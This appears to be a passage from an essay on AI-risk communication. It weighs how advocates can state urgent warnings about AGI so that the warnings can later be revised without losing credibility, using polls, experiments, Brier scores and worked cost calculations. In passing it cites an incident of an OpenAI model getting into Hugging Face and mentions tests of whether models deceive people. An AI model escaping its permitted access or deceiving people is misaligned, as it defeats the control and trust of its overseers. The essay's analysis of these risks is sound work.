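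When Gallup polled Americans about four months after the memo, 32% called the danger exaggerated, down from 41% a year earlier. That share should have risen if a retreat by such a prominent figure had discredited the cause. But Gallup thinks the Trump administration's reversal of climate policy may explain the fall, and many of the people it interviewed may never have heard of the memo.

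## Ways to state urgency so that it can be revised

Gates, Fauci and the *AI 2027* team all had to explain a change of message after making it. People who worry about AI have proposed ways to word a warning so that changing it later does less damage. Most of these make the warning attract somewhat less attention now in order to protect the ability to persuade people later, and some campaigners think that is not worth it.

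### Giving a probability

A probability is easier to revise than a predicted year, because it can change in small steps, while the year will be either right or wrong. A group that says "2028" and later "2031" seems to have made a mistake, but one that lowers its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 from 40% to 30% has much less to retract. The probability still needs a date, because "a 30% chance of AGI" is meaningless without one.

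Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues for very wide ranges, on the grounds that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. In July 2026, one Oxford researcher who favors this approach gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century. A newspaper would struggle to turn that range into a deadline, though it could still report the median without the range.

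A politician who hears "between three years and a century" may reasonably deal with something else first. The same researcher replies that uncertainty doesn't justify carrying on as usual. Governments should prepare for AI that arrives early and also start on treaties and institutions that take many years to build. The researcher adds that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. Stating the size of the loss may be essential, since students in the road-salting experiments tended to underreact to a chance of about 20%.

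### The case against hedging

Some people who fear AI think careful wording is itself a danger. One of them, debating other supporters of AI safety online, argued that urgent political action is very hard to get if every message stresses uncertainty, because politics doesn't work that way, especially in an emergency. On this view, short public messages should sound confident because the stakes are so high and there may be so little time, and anyone who wants the nuances can read further. Supporters of AI safety would lose credibility mainly with technical experts, while the people who matter now are the public and policymakers. Someone else in the debate doubted that sober, well-reasoned essays would reach everybody in time to build public support.

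*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) criticizes, from an outsider's perspective, how warnings about AI are worded. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had written in November that there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would make normal life impossible, for instance because people were "dead or enslaved." Wennerberg thought that Shlegeris had buried this estimate under dry qualifiers, and that Hubinger had announced his own as if it were a fun fact. In Wennerberg's view, the protesters whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL" at least made their point clearly.

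Bayes' rule partly supports the opponents of hedging. In the invented example, the source that said 90% was still ahead of the source that said 20% after one failed warning, and fell behind only after two. If the danger is real and a year or two away, a campaign's warnings may never fail often enough to make hedging the better choice. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments on epidemic projections, playing down uncertainty also won support at first.

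The claim that only experts will mind is less convincing. After GPT-5, White House advisers declared the warnings wrong, while specialists went on arguing about the *AI 2027* team's data. The argument also assumes that the speaker is confident. Someone who believes the probability is 20% but says 90% is misleading people, even if the cause is good.

Wennerberg objects mostly to where the qualifiers go. A one in five chance of death or enslavement within a year is alarming enough to put in the first sentence, with the reasons for doubt after it. A campaign can also make a blunt demand while admitting what it doesn't know. "Nobody knows when this is coming, so stop until you can control it" is still forceful, and a year of slow AI progress doesn't refute it. Another participant in the online debate accepted that some people would inevitably accuse campaigners of crying wolf, but thought that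 admitting uncertainty would give critics less to use.

### Publishing revisions on a schedule

If a forecaster promises a new estimate every quarter, a change of date is less newsworthy. The AI Futures Project has come close to doing this. A permanent record of past median forecasts for the same milestone would also make it harder for reporters to compare the wrong numbers.

With a record, outsiders can keep score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better:

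| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster said 20%** | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| **Forecaster said 90%** | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Over many forecasts, people get their best expected score by saying what they believe. But nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction, so the scores have to come from nearer milestones, such as what AI can do by a certain date. Someone could forecast those milestones very well and still be wrong about the danger.

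Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, thinks people spend too much time on timelines. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she wrote that the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that most timeline updates don't matter to anyone with a strong plan. She makes an exception for good estimates, such as *AI 2027*, that inform people's own work or help with outreach. Many people do need dates for their own decisions. A researcher considering a five-year project, for instance, has to ask how likely AI is to make it obsolete before it is finished. This suggests a division of labour in which forecasters publish regular updates and campaigners avoid building slogans on them.

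Any fixed timetable also needs an exception for large changes, because evidence doesn't arrive on schedule. METR's findings in November 2026 were too important to hold back until the next quarter.

### Resting the case on the control problem

Stuart Russell makes the case for urgency depend less on the date. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he answers the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell argues that if people detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, they wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

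The latest safe date to start preparing for superhuman AI is its arrival date minus the time needed to prepare. Suppose learning to control it takes 20 years, an invented figure. If it arrives in 2028, the work should have started by 2008; if it arrives in 2034, by 2014. Although moving the forecast by six years makes a large difference to a headline, it barely affects the case for starting now, because both start dates have passed.

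This position is old, not an excuse people invented when their forecasts slipped. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a co-written reply to a critic, Russell points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressly did not base his influential book on the claim that a breakthrough was near.

A warning without a date is also hard to disprove. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to claims that their company, Mechanize, will help destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer and no single unifying text. One reader objected that people shouldn't judge an argument on empirical evidence alone. That objection may be philosophically sound, but it won't help an official decide whom to believe.

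Even if a predicted date for AGI can't be tested, advocates could say what test results would show progress on the control problem. For instance, a developer might predict how each new model will behave in unfamiliar situations, including when it has a chance to deceive people, and let outsiders check. If the predictions kept coming true as models became more capable, advocates should soften their warning, even if AGI were a year away.

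The asteroid comparison has a different weakness. Astronomers would agree on the asteroid's path, but many people doubt that AI is on course to cause a disaster, and leaving out the date doesn't resolve that doubt. Some demands also depend on the danger being near. It's hard to justify asking a company to stop training a model this month because of a danger 40 years away. Elmore's phrase "too high and too close" relies partly on the danger being near.

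### Whether nearer dates persuade people

Leaving out dates may sacrifice little, because the most direct test suggests that early dates don't move the public, at least for job losses. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three messages predicting that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Nearer dates generally didn't increase concern about losing jobs. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Compared with no message, the three messages together raised concern but didn't change what policies people wanted.

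*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's account of the same experiment, says that a shorter timeline worried people slightly more, so there may be a small effect. People might also react more strongly to a nearer date for their own deaths than to one for unemployment.

The tone of a message may matter more. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about extinction from AI raised people's sense of risk the most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly by making regulation seem likely to work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

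Real incidents may persuade people better than forecasts. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservatives and liberals. The first script told them to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second script replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed like fearmongering. But focus groups are small, and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not explain all of the improvement.

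A past incident can't turn out to be a false alarm as a forecast can, though critics can still say, as Mitchell did, that it was less alarming than it sounds. The focus groups also supported six specific policies, including an emergency off switch and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly proposes campaigning on everyday harms, such as harm to jobs, relationships and mental health. It uses surveys from five countries to argue that this could create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. A campaign about jobs doesn't need a date for AGI, but a group whose real fear is extinction would have to say so, or people could fairly accuse it of hiding its motives.

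None of these studies tests what happens when people hear a source give one date for AI and then learn that the source has changed it, so the studies can't show how much a reversal damages the source's reputation.

### If the AI bubble bursts

A fall in the value of AI companies could discredit early dates all at once. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) asked readers to save the post until the bubble popped. The post was addressed to effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the work on AI risk. Bouchard predicted a crash far larger than the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors, and hoped it would lead to soul-searching among effective altruists.

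Some people who take AI risk more seriously have a related worry about a crash in AI share prices. AI safety increasingly depends on laws, and therefore on support from outsiders. If outsiders think AI safety means believing that AGI is imminent, a crash could do its credibility lasting damage. One person who described this scenario said that a 50% fall would lengthen their own timeline by perhaps a couple of years and barely change their view of how much effort the problem deserves. But the public might not distinguish between a longer timeline and a less important problem. New laws could become harder to pass for some years. AI safety groups would lose funding and cut projects. This would lower morale, which would lead to quarrels and more hostile press.

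*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* takes nearly the opposite view. A crash would leave AI companies short of money and distracted, so their executives would find it harder to resist new restrictions. Journalists would turn on them, and the public would be furious about the wasted money. Campaigners who had prepared could take advantage of this.

An AI market crash would probably help a campaign that has called the companies reckless, but one that has said AGI will arrive in two years would look as if it had believed the companies' marketing. The reaction to GPT-5 was a smaller case of this, and in Washington it hurt the people giving the warnings. Some campaigners would still accept the risk of naming a near date, because politicians rarely take strong action against something decades away. Their argument would be stronger with better evidence that near dates win support.

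A crash could delay AGI by cutting off the money for computing power. Retreating from urgent claims might then be the honest response to the evidence, even if it was embarrassing. But a crash would not show that the technology had stopped improving, since a company can build something powerful and still lose money on it.

### Saying in advance what would change the message

In 1976 Russell Alexander asked what evidence would change the vaccination plan, and nobody answered. Critics now ask much the same question of people who expect AGI soon. One asked what would convince them they were wrong if a burst bubble wouldn't.

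A group could say in advance what evidence would change its message. For example, it might promise to stop saying "within a few years" if AI still can't run a month-long research project without help by the end of 2029, and to make its warnings more urgent if AI can do so by the end of 2027. If it later changes its message, it can point to the promise, and critics will find it harder to call the change an excuse. The Oxford researcher with the 2038 median has said something similar but looser, that if greater computing power hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may require new ideas.

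Choosing the right test is difficult. Computers' failure to play good chess was once a reason to doubt that AGI was near. But when IBM's Deep Blue became good enough to challenge the world champion in 1996, its success showed very little, and AGI hadn't arrived 30 years later. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it counts as AGI. A group that ties its message to one benchmark may have to escalate over a trivial development or stay calm during a serious one.

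It would help a group to use several tests and treat them as reasons to review its message instead of automatic triggers for changing it. The group could then depart from its plan if it said why. This is weaker than a binding promise, but outsiders could still check the group's actions against the plan.

### Asking audiences to be fairer

The other proposals ask speakers to change, but one writer on AI risk thinks listeners are the bigger problem. People now accuse even honest speakers of "crying wolf" if they raise an alarm about something that turns out fine. Like Roulston and Smith, the writer thinks a bad enough danger justifies many false alarms, as many as 99 for each wolf attack if an attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. The writer admits to having answered such accusations by denying that AI safety people had ever raised a false alarm about an early GPT model,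 but now thinks such denials make things worse because they accept that a single false alarm would be shameful. People with real concerns may then keep quiet for fear of using up the movement's only chance.

Some failed warnings should still damage the reputation of whoever made them. The writer recognises that alarmists could always excuse failed warnings by pointing to the low probabilities they gave, and wants people to judge a person or movement on a detailed, well-scored record of predictions.

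One reply was that the shepherd and his neighbours have different interests. If an attack would harm the shepherd a hundred times as much as a false alarm, it makes sense for him to raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. If the neighbours would lose only ten times as much in an attack as they would by responding, their threshold is 10%. They would be right to ignore a shepherd who kept calling them out at 2%, and they might then miss the real attack. Extinction would harm everyone, but slowing AI down would hurt some people more than others, so some would reasonably want a higher probability before agreeing to it.

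Others objected that audiences overreact to false alarms, and that speakers who know this have good reason to save their credibility. A defender of the post agreed, but said people should criticise unfair reactions when they see them rather than resign themselves to them. That seems right as a long-term aim, but it's a poor plan for a campaign that expects a crisis within a few years, because it depends on changing the habits of people who mostly aren't listening.

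### When to hold a message

Even a well-worded message will sometimes stop matching the evidence, and a group then has to decide whether to change it at once. Suppose that updating its message is worth 1 unit a month, and that the group expects the new message to stay accurate for 8 months. Each reversal loses the group 6 units of credibility, and there is a 50% chance that the group will have to reverse again. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

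The gain from reversing is 8 × 1 = 8. The expected cost is 6 for the first reversal plus 0.5 × 6 for the possible second one, which makes 9. The group does slightly better to hold its message and wait. Small changes in the assumptions are enough to alter the answer:

| | Gain | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 8 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Hold |
| Each reversal costs 4 | 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Reverse |
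| 20% chance of a second reversal | 8 | 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 | Reverse |
| New message stays accurate for 12 months | 12 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Reverse |

With the original gain and the 50% chance, the group should reverse whenever the penalty for reversing is less than 8/1.5, or about 5.3 units. A smaller penalty therefore lets a group follow the evidence sooner. In the experiments on presidents, giving a good reason removed most or all of the penalty. Scheduled revisions or tests announced in advance might also reduce it.

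The chance of a second reversal matters for campaigns. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in April it moved them earlier again. A forecaster has to report such changes, but a campaign that had rewritten its slogans in January would have needed to rewrite them again within three months.

The calculation also shows a possible bias. People seem to forgive escalations more easily than retreats, so suppose a retreat does 7 units of reputational damage and an escalation does 4. A group that escalates now and has a 50% chance of retreating later expects 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 units of damage, which is less than 8, so it escalates. A group that retreats now and has a 50% chance of escalating later expects 7 + 2 = 9, which is more than 8, so it holds. Equally strong evidence would move the message towards alarm but not away from it, and a group that followed this rule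 for years would end up sounding more worried than it was.

### Keeping a slogan and hiding a belief

A group can honestly keep the same message after its forecast changes. "Pause AI" is a demand, and a group whose estimate of AGI by 2030 has fallen from 50% to 35% may still think that a pause is right. It doesn't need to change its slogan whenever its estimate changes. But it should give the new estimate to anyone who asks, and preferably publish it, because supporters may be basing decisions about their savings or careers on the old one.

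The calculation above leaves out the damage a group risks if it conceals its change of view. With the original figures, reversing is worse than holding by only 1 unit. Suppose that the group can hold its message only by hiding what it now believes, that the chance of discovery is 10%, and that discovery would do 15 units of damage. That adds 1.5 units of expected damage to holding, so the group would do better to reverse. The damage from discovery could easily be higher than 15 units, because a group caught hiding its beliefs can no longer say that it made an honest mistake. When Fauci's emails came out, it helped him that his private advice on masks matched what he had been saying in public.

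It's fair to use a confident slogan and keep the nuances elsewhere if people who read the full version would still recognise the short one. Publishing the details isn't always enough, since Krishnan felt cheated by warnings about AGI even though the *AI 2027* team had published its later medians on the first day. "AI could kill us all" is a fair short version of Shlegeris's 20%, but anyone who believes 20% and holds up a poster saying "AI will kill us all" is saying something they think is probably false.
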